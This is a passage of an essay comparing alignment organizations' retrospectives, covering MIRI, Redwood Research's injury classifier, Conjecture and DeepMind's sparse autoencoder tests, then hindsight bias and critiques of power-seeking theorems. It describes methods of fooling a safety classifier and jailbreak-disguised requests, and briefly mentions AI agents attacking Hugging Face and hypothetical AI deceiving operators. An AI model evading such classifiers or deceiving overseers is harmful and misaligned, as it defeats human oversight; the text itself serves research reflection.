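A few alignment organizations have published reviews anyway. They are easier to compare with posts by individuals if we ask who signed each review, what error they admitted, what evidence they gave, and what staff or money moved afterwards. Muehlhauser's 2012 check on the Singularity Institute's strategic plan was a precedent, but the later reviews also judge the research.

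### MIRI's unpublished research

In 2017, the year Taylor explained why she had stopped working on AAMLS, MIRI introduced a new set of research directions. Most AI systems learn by gradient descent, which makes many small adjustments to a neural network to reduce its errors. Nobody designs the finished network in detail, so it is hard to tell what goals training has given it. MIRI hoped to find other ways to build powerful AI, so that people could follow its reasoning. It kept most of this work private.

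MIRI published its review in *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), written by chief operating officer Malo Bourgon. The clearest admission is a quotation from executive director Nate Soares, who wrote that the project he was most excited about had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left to keep it as their main focus. This was partly because the work was moving too slowly, given how soon AGI might arrive. Soares didn't know whether MIRI had carried out a good idea badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory was wrong.

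The differences between those three explanations matter to anyone considering similar work, because another team could reasonably try again after a failure of execution but not after a failure of theory. Readers can't tell which explanation is right, because MIRI published too little of the research and warned that what it did publish was unrepresentative. Taylor left out the step where her grain-of-truth approach failed, but she had at least published the approach.

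A year earlier, MIRI had reported "steady progress" on the same research, along with disappointment at the concrete results. Bourgon doesn't describe a particular result that changed MIRI's leaders' minds. He says that during the pandemic many of the researchers moved into shared houses in the countryside, where they felt they got feedback faster and changed course more often, and that the biggest such change was dropping the 2017 directions.

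Some staff left MIRI because their skills suited the old work better than whatever would replace it. Others tried to rescue the research or moved to new experiments. MIRI expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020 and between $6 million and $7.5 million in 2021. It had already received about $6.4 million in 2020 and had just won another $563,000, so it held no formal winter fundraiser. It said it would make its case to donors once its plans were firmer. This was fair to donors. It also meant MIRI admitted the failure when it didn't urgently need their money, much as individual authors tend to do.

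Readers learned more from some sources than from others. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) mentions "less concrete progress than we expected" and a decision to scale the work back, which is milder than Soares's verdict. One forum reader thought the full update meant that MIRI was abandoning its older research too. Someone evidently at MIRI replied that only the 2017 directions were being scaled back and that work on agent foundations continued.

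### Redwood Research's injury classifier

Redwood Research gave much more evidence for a narrower failure. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) reported an attempt to make a language model extremely reliable at one task. The model continued short pieces of fiction, and a second model, the classifier, had to block any continuation in which somebody got hurt. Redwood chose injuries as a stand-in for catastrophes, where a single failure could be too many.

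Redwood used adversarial training, in which people search for examples that fool the classifier and researchers add those examples to its training data. Redwood built a tool to help its contractors search, for instance by suggesting replacement words that would make an injury look harmless to the classifier.

Daniel Ziegler, who posts as dmz, reviewed the project that September in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (dmz, 2022). Redwood had wanted a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never let an injury through, but the project "fell well short" of that goal. According to figures readers quoted in comments, the failure rate was about 2.4 percent without a filter and 0.002 or 0.003 percent with one. The improvement came from having a strict filter at all, and adversarial training had not reduced the rate on randomly sampled text.

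Follow-up tests gave worse results. Ziegler reports that the classifier hadn't learned the roughly 6,000 adversarial examples well. With the threshold set at 50 percent, it classified more than 99 percent of the held-out rewrites as safe, although 79 percent of the rewrites in the training set contained injuries. If the two sets were similar, it missed at least 78 of every 79 rewrites with injuries. The working filter used a much stricter threshold and therefore blocked more. Using the tool, a colleague took about 40 minutes to write a passage in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave it a 0.10 percent chance of containing an injury, low enough to pass even the strict filter.

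Redwood Research traced the failure to three decisions:

- It had told contractors to make the classifier as confident as possible that an injurious text was safe. They naturally wrote borderline cases, such as a remark implying that somebody's throat had been cut the day before, so the classifier never trained on the worst failures.
- It had retrained the classifier only once while contractors were using the final version of the tool. They could repeat the same few tricks, and the classifier could learn to recognize those tricks without getting better at recognizing injuries.
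- It had picked a task at which a model could fail through ignorance. A classifier that doesn't understand a scene will let an injury through however well its training has gone, and a bigger model would fix that without teaching anyone much about alignment.

The third criticism concerns what the experiment could have shown. The catastrophes Redwood worried about require skill, such as hacking a data centre and feeding its operators false readings, so an AI can avoid them by not attempting them. Redwood proposed counting only vividly described injuries as failures and training the writing model itself, so that a model too weak to describe an injury would almost never fail.

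Ziegler also regrets that the tone of Redwood's first blog post about the work was too positive, and Redwood added a notice to the top of that post. Redwood had said, for example, that contractors with its tool could find a failure every 13 minutes for about $8, roughly 1,000 times more cheaply than by another method, apparently random sampling. A reader pointed out in the comments that people without the tool would also do far better than random sampling. When Redwood compared people with and without the tool, it found that the tool only doubled their speed, at least for the fairly weak examples they were finding.

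One LessWrong user later praised the review for showing that people on the forum who overstate something can "say 'oops', learn and move on". The praise is deserved, but Ziegler didn't give up the agenda. He thought the project was too flawed to count as a negative result for adversarial training, which he still considered one of the most promising ways to prevent catastrophic failures. The team moved to simpler tasks that a computer could check.

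The following March, critics writing on the EA Forum understood that the project had been largely dropped, and counted about ten departures from Redwood as a whole. If they were right, Redwood published its careful review while it still planned to continue the project and only later decided to stop, so explaining that decision would take a second review.

### Conjecture after eight months

Conjecture's *a retrospective after 8 months of work* (2022) covers the whole company. Conjecture started in March 2022 with three founders and five early employees, and it published the review on 23 November. The Alignment Forum copy lists Connor Leahy, Sid Black, Gabriel Alfour and Chris Scammell as authors.

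Conjecture concludes that most of its efforts had made no meaningful progress on alignment, and reviews its projects one by one. Its interpretability team had proposed that the basic units of a neural network are polytopes, which are regions of the network's activation space, instead of single neurons. Conjecture calls the practical value so far "negligible", because the idea gave researchers nothing new to do. *Simulators*, a popular essay about how to think of models like GPT, had helped many readers, but not the experienced researchers who already had their own intuitions. The company's work on how to do alignment research had mostly pointed to the hard problem without making real progress on it.

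Conjecture had also run Refine, an incubator for independent researchers. Its five participants learned a lot about the field but didn't produce the radically different agendas the organizers had hoped for, so Conjecture decided not to run it again in the foreseeable future.

Conjecture's most useful admission is that it spent a few months making its research easier for funders to understand, which slowed the research and mattered less for fundraising than expected. It also admits that it polished its papers for too long, partly for fear of embarrassment. Taylor had a similar worry about writing for outsiders, though in Conjecture's case the outsiders were its funders.

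Conjecture then narrowed its research to a single agenda, adopted shorter cycles of work and set up a product team. It said it should have started building products and approaching venture capital investors earlier. It was also hiring for more than nine jobs, with a deadline three weeks away, so the review also advertised Conjecture to people who like working somewhere self-critical.

LessWrong's Ben Pace appreciated that Conjecture distinguished between releasing things it liked and making progress on alignment. Another reader agreed with the main conclusions. But Leahy and his co-authors were looking for results that make people say "woah, that really works", a standard nearly every alignment organization would have failed, and eight months is very little time to produce such a result. Readers therefore can't tell from Conjecture's admission that it fell short whether polytopes were a bad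 idea or an unfinished one. Conjecture later replaced interpretability as its main focus with a new agenda, which it called cognitive emulation.

### Google DeepMind's tests of sparse autoencoders

In 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team published the review with the best evidence. Smith, Rajamanoharan and six colleagues, including Rohin Shah and Neel Nanda, explain that they, like much of their field, had put a lot of effort into sparse autoencoders (SAEs) without knowing how well the tool worked.

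As a language model processes text, it represents each piece of a word as a long list of numbers, x. An SAE tries to rewrite that list as a sum of simpler patterns:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ.

Each d is a fixed pattern, the corresponding f measures how strongly it is present, and b is a constant. There may be many thousands of patterns, but training pushes nearly all the f values to zero for any given piece of text. Researchers hope each pattern will match a concept a person would recognize, such as a city or an insult. They can't check this directly, because nobody has a list of the concepts a language model uses.

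The team therefore tested SAEs indirectly. If SAEs were eventually going to help with something as hard as detecting deception, they should already be competitive with ordinary methods at some useful task. The team chose the task of detecting harmful intent in user requests, including requests disguised by a jailbreak (text designed to get a model to break its rules).

The ordinary method was a linear probe. It calculates

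w · x + c

and flags the request if the result is above zero, with w and c fitted to labelled examples. The SAE version used only a few of the f values instead of all the numbers in x. The team expected this restriction to help. A probe with access to everything might latch on to accidental features of its training data, while one limited to a few meaningful concepts should cope better with unfamiliar requests.

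They trained the probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets, with jailbreaks that hadn't appeared in training. Some examples looked dangerous but weren't, such as a user quoting a harmful request and asking only how many words it contained. A detector that responds to dangerous words would flag that as readily as the original request.

The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar requests. A probe that used a single SAE pattern couldn't fit its own training data. One that used about 20 patterns could, but it did clearly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar requests.

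Smith and colleagues then looked for faults in their own comparison. The original SAEs had not been trained on real chat responses, but adding some to the training data closed only about half the gap. They also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of x (the sum on the right of the first formula). It did significantly worse on unfamiliar requests than a probe trained on x itself, which suggests that the SAE was losing information about harmful intent.

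The SAEs' one success was revealing that the harmful and harmless training examples were formatted differently, with clues such as a bracket at the end that a probe could use to tell them apart without detecting harmfulness. The team removed these clues for both methods, and acknowledged that this slightly favoured the linear probe, which might otherwise have learned them. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a parallel study by Kantamneni and colleagues, found that simple methods could spot such problems about as well, and that adding SAE probes to a collection of other probes brought no consistent improvement.

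One failed task is limited evidence against a general tool. The model may not represent "harmful intent" as a single concept, in which case the SAE could be working correctly while the linear probe mixes many concepts together. Smith and colleagues raise this possibility, and write that their result persuaded them to change direction only in combination with other groups' failures at using SAEs to remove knowledge from models and to steer them. They argue that if SAEs were a big step forward, it shouldn't be so hard to find convincing cases where they outperform other methods.

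The team stopped prioritizing basic research on SAEs, at least for a while. It turned to comparing related models, studying models that researchers had deliberately made deceptive, and interpreting models that reason step by step. It kept SAEs as a tool for exploring unexplained behaviour, and said it might return to the basic research if, for example, there were significant progress on SAEs' core problems. It also guessed that the field as a whole had invested too much in SAEs.

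Later evidence supports the decision. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data with known features, because the concepts in a real model are unknown. SAEs recovered only 9 percent of the known features. Real language models may differ from the artificial data, but the DeepMind team was right not to assume that SAEs were accurate.

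### How the four reviews compare

| Organization | Who signed | Error admitted | Evidence | What moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, 2020 | Chief operating officer, quoting the executive director | Too little progress, cause unknown | The leaders' judgement | Some researchers left, others changed projects |
| Redwood, 2022 | The paper's first author | Weak training examples, too little retraining, a poor choice of task, an overly positive announcement | Follow-up tests and a passage that fooled the classifier | The team switched to simpler tasks |
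| Conjecture, 2022 | Four named authors | Too much polish, and research shaped for funders | Its own assessment of each project | It closed Refine and started a product team |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Eight researchers | Probably too much investment in SAEs | A comparison with a simpler method | The team took up other interpretability research |

Redwood and DeepMind give readers numbers to check, but each reviews only one method. MIRI and Conjecture review a much larger part of their work, but mostly ask readers to trust their judgment. This makes sense, since nobody can run a controlled experiment on a company's strategy the way researchers can test a classifier in an afternoon. But it means that reviews tend to offer the least evidence about the decisions that involve the most money.

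Because the reviews are signed, a reader can ask Soares or Ziegler a question in the comments. The signatures also make the reviews closer to individual retrospectives than the organizations' names suggest. But unlike Taylor, who opened with a disclaimer that she spoke only for herself, these authors could commit their colleagues to a change of plan. Turner and Kurzeja's negative result on steering Gemini also came from Google DeepMind, but they didn't announce a new direction for a team.

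Organizations write less about motives in their reviews than individual researchers do. Turner wrote that he had kept proving theorems because it felt good, but MIRI, Redwood and DeepMind wrote hardly anything of that kind. Conjecture's remark about embarrassment is the exception. An organization can identify a bad procedure without blaming anyone, but explaining why its staff went along with it usually means discussing particular people.

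### Closed projects and missing reviews

Some reviews appear only once a project has ended. In May 2023, Søren Elverlin posted lessons from AISafety.com, which he called a failed alignment start-up in the title. The post, which he signed alone, scored 105 points. LessWrong's tag also includes a 2019 post-mortem of the education project RAISE, with 161 points, and a 2025 post announcing that the Center for AI Policy had shut down. These authors had no next fundraising round to protect, so they were freer to be candid than MIRI or Conjecture. Their posts are mainly about ventures, though, and a start-up can fail for reasons unrelated to its research.

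Other research directions seem to have ended without a public review. OpenAI set up a Superalignment team in 2023 to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and dissolved it in 2024. No public review of the team's agenda in OpenAI's name is easy to find. This is weak evidence that none exists, because OpenAI could have published one in a technical paper or a blog post that nobody tagged on LessWrong. Former members may also have discussed parts of the work elsewhere, and people at OpenAI may have assessed it without publishing the result.

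Companies do publish reports when something goes visibly wrong. In August 2026, OpenAI released its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, about an attack by its own AI agents on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from the same month, describes a halt to outside cybersecurity evaluations and a pause in some of its riskier training. Such reports explain what happened and what safeguards followed, but a company could repair all of those safeguards without asking whether its alignment research was on the right track.

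An organization also has less control over when it reviews an incident than when it reviews a failing agenda. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack before OpenAI identified its agents as the likely cause. An unproductive research team has no outside victim, so the people a review might embarrass decide when to do one.

### Reviews of the whole field

Individuals sometimes review the whole field's agendas when organizations don't review their own. Wentworth did this in his December 2024 post-mortem of alignment research, written as he lost faith in a shared paradigm. He compared researchers to someone who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. In his view, they choose problems where they can make visible progress and avoid the ones most likely to determine whether advanced AI is safe.

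Richard Ngo's five-part series from 2026 is more historical and names many more people. Ngo joined DeepMind in 2018 and OpenAI in 2021, so he saw some of the events himself. In his account, alignment researchers planned to make alignment advance faster than AI capabilities, but mostly achieved the reverse. He calls this pattern "pessimization", which means pushing the world away from one's stated goal.

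His second post, *What just happened?*, describes how he thinks it happened at OpenAI. Researchers there justified work on RLHF as a step towards safer systems. Some also worked on WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet, arguing that looking things up would make models more honest. ChatGPT then inherited methods and code from both. Ngo says someone on the team at the time described it to him as "WebGPT minus the Web".

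This reopens the dispute over Christiano's review of RLHF. Christiano had argued that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it to imitate good dialogues. Ngo sides with Habryka and adds two pieces of evidence. First, OpenAI reported that people preferred the outputs of a small model trained with RLHF to those of a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size. Ngo takes the larger model to have been trained by imitation, and if he is right, the result directly challenges Christiano's claim. Second, Ngo says that Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, hadn't been through RLHF and behaved erratically. This evidence is weaker because Bing and ChatGPT differed in many other ways.

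Ngo's best argument concerns "overhangs". If AI developers have plenty of computing power but poor algorithms, a sudden improvement in algorithms could produce a dangerous jump. Some researchers, including Christiano in his defence of RLHF, therefore argued for making progress early. That argument works only if something else, such as the supply of chips, still holds AI back later. But other people concerned about safety were speeding those things up too, and Ngo cites a $400 million investment aimed at a bottleneck in chip production. Each decision could look reasonable by itself, but together they left nothing to slow progress down. A review of any single agenda would probably miss this, which is a good reason to review the field as well.

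One commenter offered a simpler explanation for the outcome, arguing that improving AI capabilities was much easier than solving alignment and that drawing attention to AGI was bound to make some people race towards it. If no available strategy would have done much better, the result isn't evidence that anyone reasoned badly. Ngo doesn't claim to know that speeding up AI was bad overall. He says his concern is that people who produce the opposite of what they intend, in a community that doesn't hold them to account, shouldn't be trusted with great power.

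### Wei Dai on MIRI's early plan

In the top comment under Ngo's first post, Wei Dai accused him of judging MIRI too leniently. Ngo had written that Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, was wrong about AGI for eight years. Wei Dai replied that MIRI had spent a comparable period planning to build a self-improving Friendly AI with a small team and perhaps only one philosopher. He added that if Open Philanthropy had given MIRI more money in 2016, the money would have funded that attempt.

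Ngo answered that he mostly blamed Karnofsky for making a very similar mistake straight after those eight years, not for the eight years themselves, and asked for a source showing that MIRI still had its plan in 2016. Dai replied that MIRI had stated the plan around 2013, and that he couldn't remember or find a clear retraction until much later. He also recalled that Taylor told him some time after 2016 that MIRI was recruiting for a serious push towards AGI. Dai noted that by 2016 MIRI was moving from an AI that would act on humanity's values as a whole towards one for a limited task, but he didn't think this affected his point much.

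Ngo also argued that MIRI's plan at least failed gracefully, because its first step was to solve agent foundations and a team that gets stuck on the mathematics does little damage. He later wrote that he was frustrated to see Dai's comment at the top of the page when it engaged so little with his post. He added that Dai was probably overstating how far MIRI meant to build the AI itself. But his second post cites Dai's comment for the view that MIRI had tried to justify building AGI, so he seems to have accepted at least part of it.

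A LessWrong user who had spent several hours a week with MIRI researchers for about a decade remembered a different plan from the one Dai described, which was to make technical progress, build up a public research field and help important decision-makers think more clearly. In a 2024 summary of its history, MIRI similarly wrote that from 2013 it had focused on agent foundations and on giving alignment research outside MIRI a good start. Neither account rules out Dai's, because an organization could do all of this while still intending to build the AI itself at the end.

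The disagreement is a good example of how hard it is to reconstruct a change of plan without a retrospective. In 2008, Yudkowsky publicly retracted his plan to build AI as fast as possible, and people can still read what he gave up and why. To work out what happened to the next plan, Dai and Ngo had to rely on the absence of a document and on a remembered conversation. MIRI had reviewed its budgets, its yearly progress and eventually its 2017 research, but a reader could read all of those reviews and still not know when MIRI had stopped planning to build a Friendly AI.

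### Judging a field and judging oneself

Neither Wentworth nor Ngo quite uses a review of the field to avoid discussing his own failures. An author could do so, because blame spread across hundreds of people does little harm to any of them, and the author appears to be the one who noticed the problem. Wentworth published his 2024 edition of *The Plan* at about the same time, and it includes the failed image editor and his lower estimate of the chance of success.

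Ngo makes some admissions in the series. He found that he had strongly downvoted an old post about the lack of criticism of AI companies, and thinks he was afraid of alienating OpenAI. He writes that he is horrified by how sycophantic he used to be. Elsewhere he has written that he and others made a significant mistake by pushing alignment researchers to adopt the concepts of mainstream machine learning. That mistake is closer to an error about research.

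But each review favours the kind of work its author now prefers. Wentworth thinks the field avoids fundamental problems, and he works on a fundamental theory. Ngo considers agent foundations the only part of alignment research that is reliably good to promote. Either could be right, though neither applies the same scrutiny to the approach he recommends. One commenter on Ngo's post did scrutinize agent foundations. He had contributed an early result to the subject, and he wrote that it had little connection to aligning the AI systems that companies are building now. He called it "only" an extremely fun field of mathematics and philosophy, and said he just loved doing it.

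Ngo also hadn't shown the series to most of the people he discusses, because there were so many of them, and he invited corrections. He can describe what OpenAI's researchers did and what some of them told him, but not what Christiano privately doubted in 2018 or when a team at OpenAI might have decided that its work was helping capabilities more than safety. Only the people involved can report that, and Ngo acknowledges this when he thanks Christiano for recording his thinking in enough detail to criticize.

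## How far to trust these accounts, and whether they change what others do

Only the people who worked on an agenda can say what they doubted at the time. But they usually write retrospectives after they know how the work turned out, which makes it hard to judge their earlier decisions fairly.

### Hindsight

In an experiment published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had participants read a short passage about the 1814 fighting between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, then estimate how likely each of four outcomes had been. Those who didn't know the result gave a British victory about a 34 percent chance on average, while those told that the British had won gave it about 57 percent. Participants told that the Gurkhas had won gave a Gurkha victory about 38 percent, compared with 21 percent among those who didn't know the result. In a follow-up, Fischhoff asked people to answer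 as if they hadn't heard the result, and they still gave it too much weight.

Psychologists call this hindsight bias, and it is a serious problem for retrospectives because LessWrong's test for a postmortem is whether the author could have reasoned better with the information available at the time. Fischhoff's participants were bad at this kind of judgement, even about a war they had no stake in. We should therefore expect authors to make a failed agenda look more obviously doomed than it was. Turner now finds his old examples of household robots "quaint", but in 2018 it was reasonable to expect advanced AI to come from trial-and-error training in simulated worlds.

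Old records can correct an author's memory. In his 2022 retrospective, Turner was puzzled that he had recently lost faith in older approaches, including AUP, without learning of any specific objection. But less than a year earlier, in September 2021, he had told Filan on AXRP that maximizing an objective seemed "an unnatural or improper frame" for producing the properties people want from a very powerful AI. He connected this doubt to his work on power-seeking. An AUP agent also maximizes an objective, so this was a fairly specific objection to the method. He probably lost faith more gradually than he remembered.

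Authors also choose which failures to report, and where. Turner had discovered four of his six main mistakes only a few months before he published them, so his list may reflect what he was thinking about that spring as much as which mistakes had harmed his research most over four years. Christiano made one of his most important concessions about RLHF in a comment, where many readers of the main post would have missed it.

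Another problem is that authors tend to judge an old agenda by the standards of the one that replaced it. On 16 May 2023, Turner added a note to the top of *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, the forum post about his theorems. He called the post "beautiful, correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He also warned that it would probably harm readers' intuitions unless they had already absorbed *Reward is not the optimization target*, his own later essay, which he recommended above everything else he had written on alignment.

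The verdict therefore depends on whether the later essay is right. In it, Turner predicts that systems trained by deep reinforcement learning won't come to value reward primarily and for its own sake. If that prediction turned out to be false and some advanced systems mainly pursued reward, theorems about maximizing reward would be more relevant to them than Turner's note suggests.

### What makes a retrospective checkable

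Few authors have a written forecast to compare with what happened, but a post can be checkable in other ways too. Four features help:

- **Dated expectations:** the author quotes what they expected, and when, before the result was known.
- **A stated reason for stopping:** readers can tell what evidence or argument changed the author's mind.
- **Named dead ends:** the author says which approach failed and at what step.
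- **An outside reader:** someone else who knows the work confirms or disputes the diagnosis in public.

The scores below give 0 for a missing feature, 1 for a partial one and 2 for a clear one.

| Feature | Taylor, 2017 | Turner, 2022 | Wentworth, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dated expectations | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Reason for stopping | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Named dead ends | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Outside reader | 1 | 2 | 1 |
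| Total | 4 | 4 | 6 |

Of these accounts, Taylor's gives the best reasons for stopping, because she explains how she chose the problems and why that choice led to slow progress. She calls inductive ambiguity a probable dead end but doesn't say which step failed. MIRI's low scores for its own work in 2016 confirm that progress was slow, but they don't confirm her explanation. Turner explained why he called AUP pointless only after a reader asked, but Krakovna then tested his judgement in the comments.

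Wentworth scores highest because he admitted that a dated forecast about the field had failed, and described what he had tried with the image editor. He loses a point because he explained why he stopped that project but not what would make him stop the agenda. He also clarified his earlier success with an image network in response to a reader's question. The clarification is useful, but it isn't an independent check of the main argument.

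Another reader could reasonably change several of these scores by a point. The scores measure only how easily someone could catch an error, so a high-scoring post can still be wrong. For example, Wentworth's forecast about the field was easy to check, but his belief that abstraction is the main bottleneck is much harder to test.

### Thorstad's objections to the power-seeking theorems

An accurate retrospective may still not affect anyone else's work. The power-seeking theorems are a good test because Turner's doubts about them are public and dated, and philosophers outside the forum have since criticized the same theorems. If his doubts had spread, these critics would be among the most likely to mention them.

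*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), by the philosopher David Thorstad, starts from Joe Carlsmith's argument that AI could cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Carlsmith argues that people will be able to build powerful AI agents and will have strong incentives to do so, that agents with bad goals will be much easier to build than safe ones, and that some of those with bad goals will seek power until humanity has permanently lost control. Parts of this argument rely on instrumental convergence.

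Thorstad separates three claims that people often confuse. The weakest is that power would help with many goals. A stronger claim is that many intelligent agents would pursue power. The strongest, which Carlsmith's argument depends on, is that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, for example, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people's welfare.

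Thorstad raised five objections to power-seeking theorems in 2024. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, June 2026) keeps two of them as separate objections and adds a third. Turner and his co-authors had already made points close to most of these objections.

| Objection | Year | Closest point by Turner or his co-authors |
|---|---|---|
| The theorems concern keeping options open, not taking power from people | Both | The theorems don't prove that superintelligent AI will seek power |
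| The models treat an agent as clever enough to take over but as simple as a basic reinforcement learner | 2024 | Optimal policies are a poor guide to trained systems |
| The theorems ignore the choices designers make | 2024 | Designers usually try to specify a good reward |
| A simple technical change might remove the threat | Both | No close match |
| The agents in the models have no moral understanding | 2024 | A robot running on a language model would understand what its owner wants |
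| Counting possible reward functions doesn't predict an agent's behaviour | 2026 | Reward functions aren't the goals that training produces |

The first objection is correct, but it counts more against people who cite the theorems carelessly than against the theorems themselves. Turner and his co-authors only conjectured that optimal agents would gather resources at other agents' expense. Thorstad points out that an agent with "power" in their sense is well placed to achieve its goals, whether those are to benefit humanity or to drink green tea.

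He illustrates the objection about a technical change with the earlier robot at a junction, which has shutdown on the left and three end states on the right. A designer replaces shutdown with "Dreamland", a set of 12 harmless states, such as counting different sheep, that the robot can move between freely but never leave. If the robot draws each state's reward at random and cares enough about the long run, the best of the 15 states is in Dreamland 80 percent of the time. By the logic of the theorems, most such robots would now turn left.

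Thorstad thinks this leaves a defender of the theorems with two bad options. One is to accept the result, which means that designers have an easy way to make an AI harmless. The other is to say that a sophisticated AI would see that counting one sheep is much like counting another. He has considerable sympathy for this answer, and it seems right. But it means giving up the method that made shutdown look unlikely, which was to count states as if an agent were equally likely to value any of them.

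Thorstad's newest objection is the most damaging because it applies even to a careful statement of the theorems. The proof counts how many ways of swapping an agent's rewards favour staying switched on. Thorstad replies that an agent acts on the values it has, not on swapped versions of them. For example, he values helping an old lady across the street more than robbing her. Swapping those two values would make him a robber, but he didn't avoid that merely by luck. Adding options such as blackmailing or murdering her creates many more bad value functions without making him any more dangerous.

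Much of the disagreement among alignment researchers is about whether training shapes an AI's values as reliably as upbringing shapes a decent person's. Thorstad supports his optimism partly with a conversation in which he asked GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused. A model's answer in such a conversation is weak evidence of what an agent would do with real power. But his criticism does show that the theorems can't settle the question, which is most of what he claims.

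### Whether the critics knew of Turner's doubts

Thorstad set out his five objections in November 2024, a month after Turner published his reflections, but didn't mention Turner's doubts. He did distinguish between what a system is rewarded for in training and what it learns to pursue internally, which is close to the central point of *Reward is not the optimization target*, but he credited other researchers. His 2026 paper doesn't mention the doubts in its text or reference list, more than three years after Turner called the forum post practically irrelevant to alignment.

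This silence is surprising because Turner's note would have helped Thorstad's case. Turner is the theorem's lead author, and he says in the note that the theorem is irrelevant in practice. Thorstad does cite informal sources, including an Alignment Forum post by Ajeya Cotra and a post from his own blog. Most likely, he hadn't seen the note. He might instead have decided that an author's opinion doesn't affect whether an argument works, but readers would still have wanted to know Turner's view.

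Seeing Turner's note might have changed which paper Thorstad examined in detail. In it, Turner told readers of the old post that the 2022 follow-up had moved away from optimal policies and treated reward functions more realistically. Thorstad cites that follow-up, but he concentrates on the 2021 theorems and expects many of his remarks to apply to later ones. His best objection probably does apply to the follow-up, which still counts how many settings lead to each outcome. It is less clear whether objections that depend on the details of the older model also apply.

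Thorstad also lists the 2021 paper among academic defences of concern about existential risk, though by September 2024 Turner was much less worried about technical alignment. Another mistake suggests that a citation can badly misdescribe a work. Thorstad names a 2020 chapter by "Turner and Schneider" as one of the theorems that followed Turner's, but the chapter, by Cody Turner and Susan Schneider, is about merging human brains with AI. He probably confused two people called Turner.

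Two papers by one philosopher are a small sample. A better test would be to collect every paper since May 2023 that relies on the theorems and count how many mention that Turner now considers them misleading. Papers that use the theorems to argue that AI is dangerous would be especially informative, because anyone making that argument, unlike Thorstad, would have a reason to leave out Turner's doubts.

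### Why a caveat on a forum may not reach readers of the paper

Academics usually find a theorem through a citation or a search engine, and both tend to lead to the published paper. In August 2026 the conference's page for the paper by Turner and colleagues had no correction notice, and the abstract still described the work as a way to clarify whether intelligent reinforcement learning agents would seek power. Turner put his note on a different page, where it mainly reaches people who already follow his work. He also added disclaimers to an updated version of the paper, but people who read an earlier copy won't see them.

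A notice on the conference page would reach many more of the right readers, since anyone who followed the citation would see it. But it would be harder to arrange than an edit to a post, because the paper's five authors would presumably all have to agree on the wording. There is also no mathematical error to correct. Turner still thinks the theorems are true, and journals and conferences have well-established ways to announce that a result is false, but not to warn that a true result is misleading.

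Readers can miss even a warning inside the paper. Turner and colleagues write in their conclusion that learned policies are rarely optimal and that their results "do not mathematically *prove*" that superintelligent agents will seek power. In the 2026 paper, Thorstad quotes a bolder passage from the preceding discussion, including the conjecture about resources, but not this warning.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* also has a technical caveat to its title, in an appendix that few readers are likely to reach. An action that gains more power in the paper's sense can be the wrong one for most goals. Suppose one route leads to three end states, and a shorter route leads to two of the same three. The longer route has more POWER (3/4 against 2/3), but it is the better choice only when its extra end state has the highest reward, which happens a third of the time.

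The warnings in the original paper also don't cover Turner's later doubts, which concern its whole picture of reward. When an author's view has changed that much, the best correction is probably a short new paper that explains why, which other academics can cite. Turner partly did this with the 2022 follow-up, but his hesitation about sharing it appears in his forum announcement.

### Influence that leaves no citation

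Citations may be a poor measure of how retrospectives influence other researchers. Many alignment researchers write mainly for each other, and doubts can spread through a small field by conversation. The literature wouldn't show that someone had dropped a plan to extend the theorems after reading Turner's note, or that an adviser had sent the note to a student. If this happens often, retrospectives could be quite influential even though academic critics never mention them.

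Some evidence supports this view. When Turner objected to Krakovna's later work on power-seeking, she replied that she wasn't assuming agents optimize training reward, and offered to make this clearer. His doubts were affecting how a leading researcher on the same subject explained her work, while Thorstad's papers didn't mention them. Questions from other people also prompted Bailey's first report, so there is some demand for this kind of advice.

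Private advice has also changed researchers' plans, as Amodei's did for Christiano and Critch's did for Turner. In each case, the advice addressed a decision the researcher was facing. A retrospective can't be tailored to each reader's circumstances, but it gives advisers a detailed example to point to.

Researchers who say that an agenda retrospective made them change their own plans are much harder to find. One reader of Turner's 2022 post wrote up some ideas the same day, but in response to Turner's remarks on social pressure, not his verdict on AUP. Krakovna agreed that impact measures weren't very useful, but she had already moved on from them. Barnes and Christiano recommended against further human experiments on debate, yet other researchers kept looking for ways to make debate work. That may have been the right response, and it suggests a clear description of a failure can also attract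 people to a problem.

The best documented change of plan, the Google DeepMind team's turn away from sparse autoencoders, came from technical results. A reader can compare such results with their own project fairly directly. An author's statement that an agenda felt hopeless is harder to apply, especially for a reader who thinks they might be better suited to the work.

Someone could look for the missing influence by asking applicants to training programmes or funds which problems they considered and rejected, and why. Counting projects on impact measures before and after July 2022 would be easier but much less informative. ChatGPT came out that November and drew researchers towards language models, so interest in Turner's old problem might have fallen even if he had never written about it.
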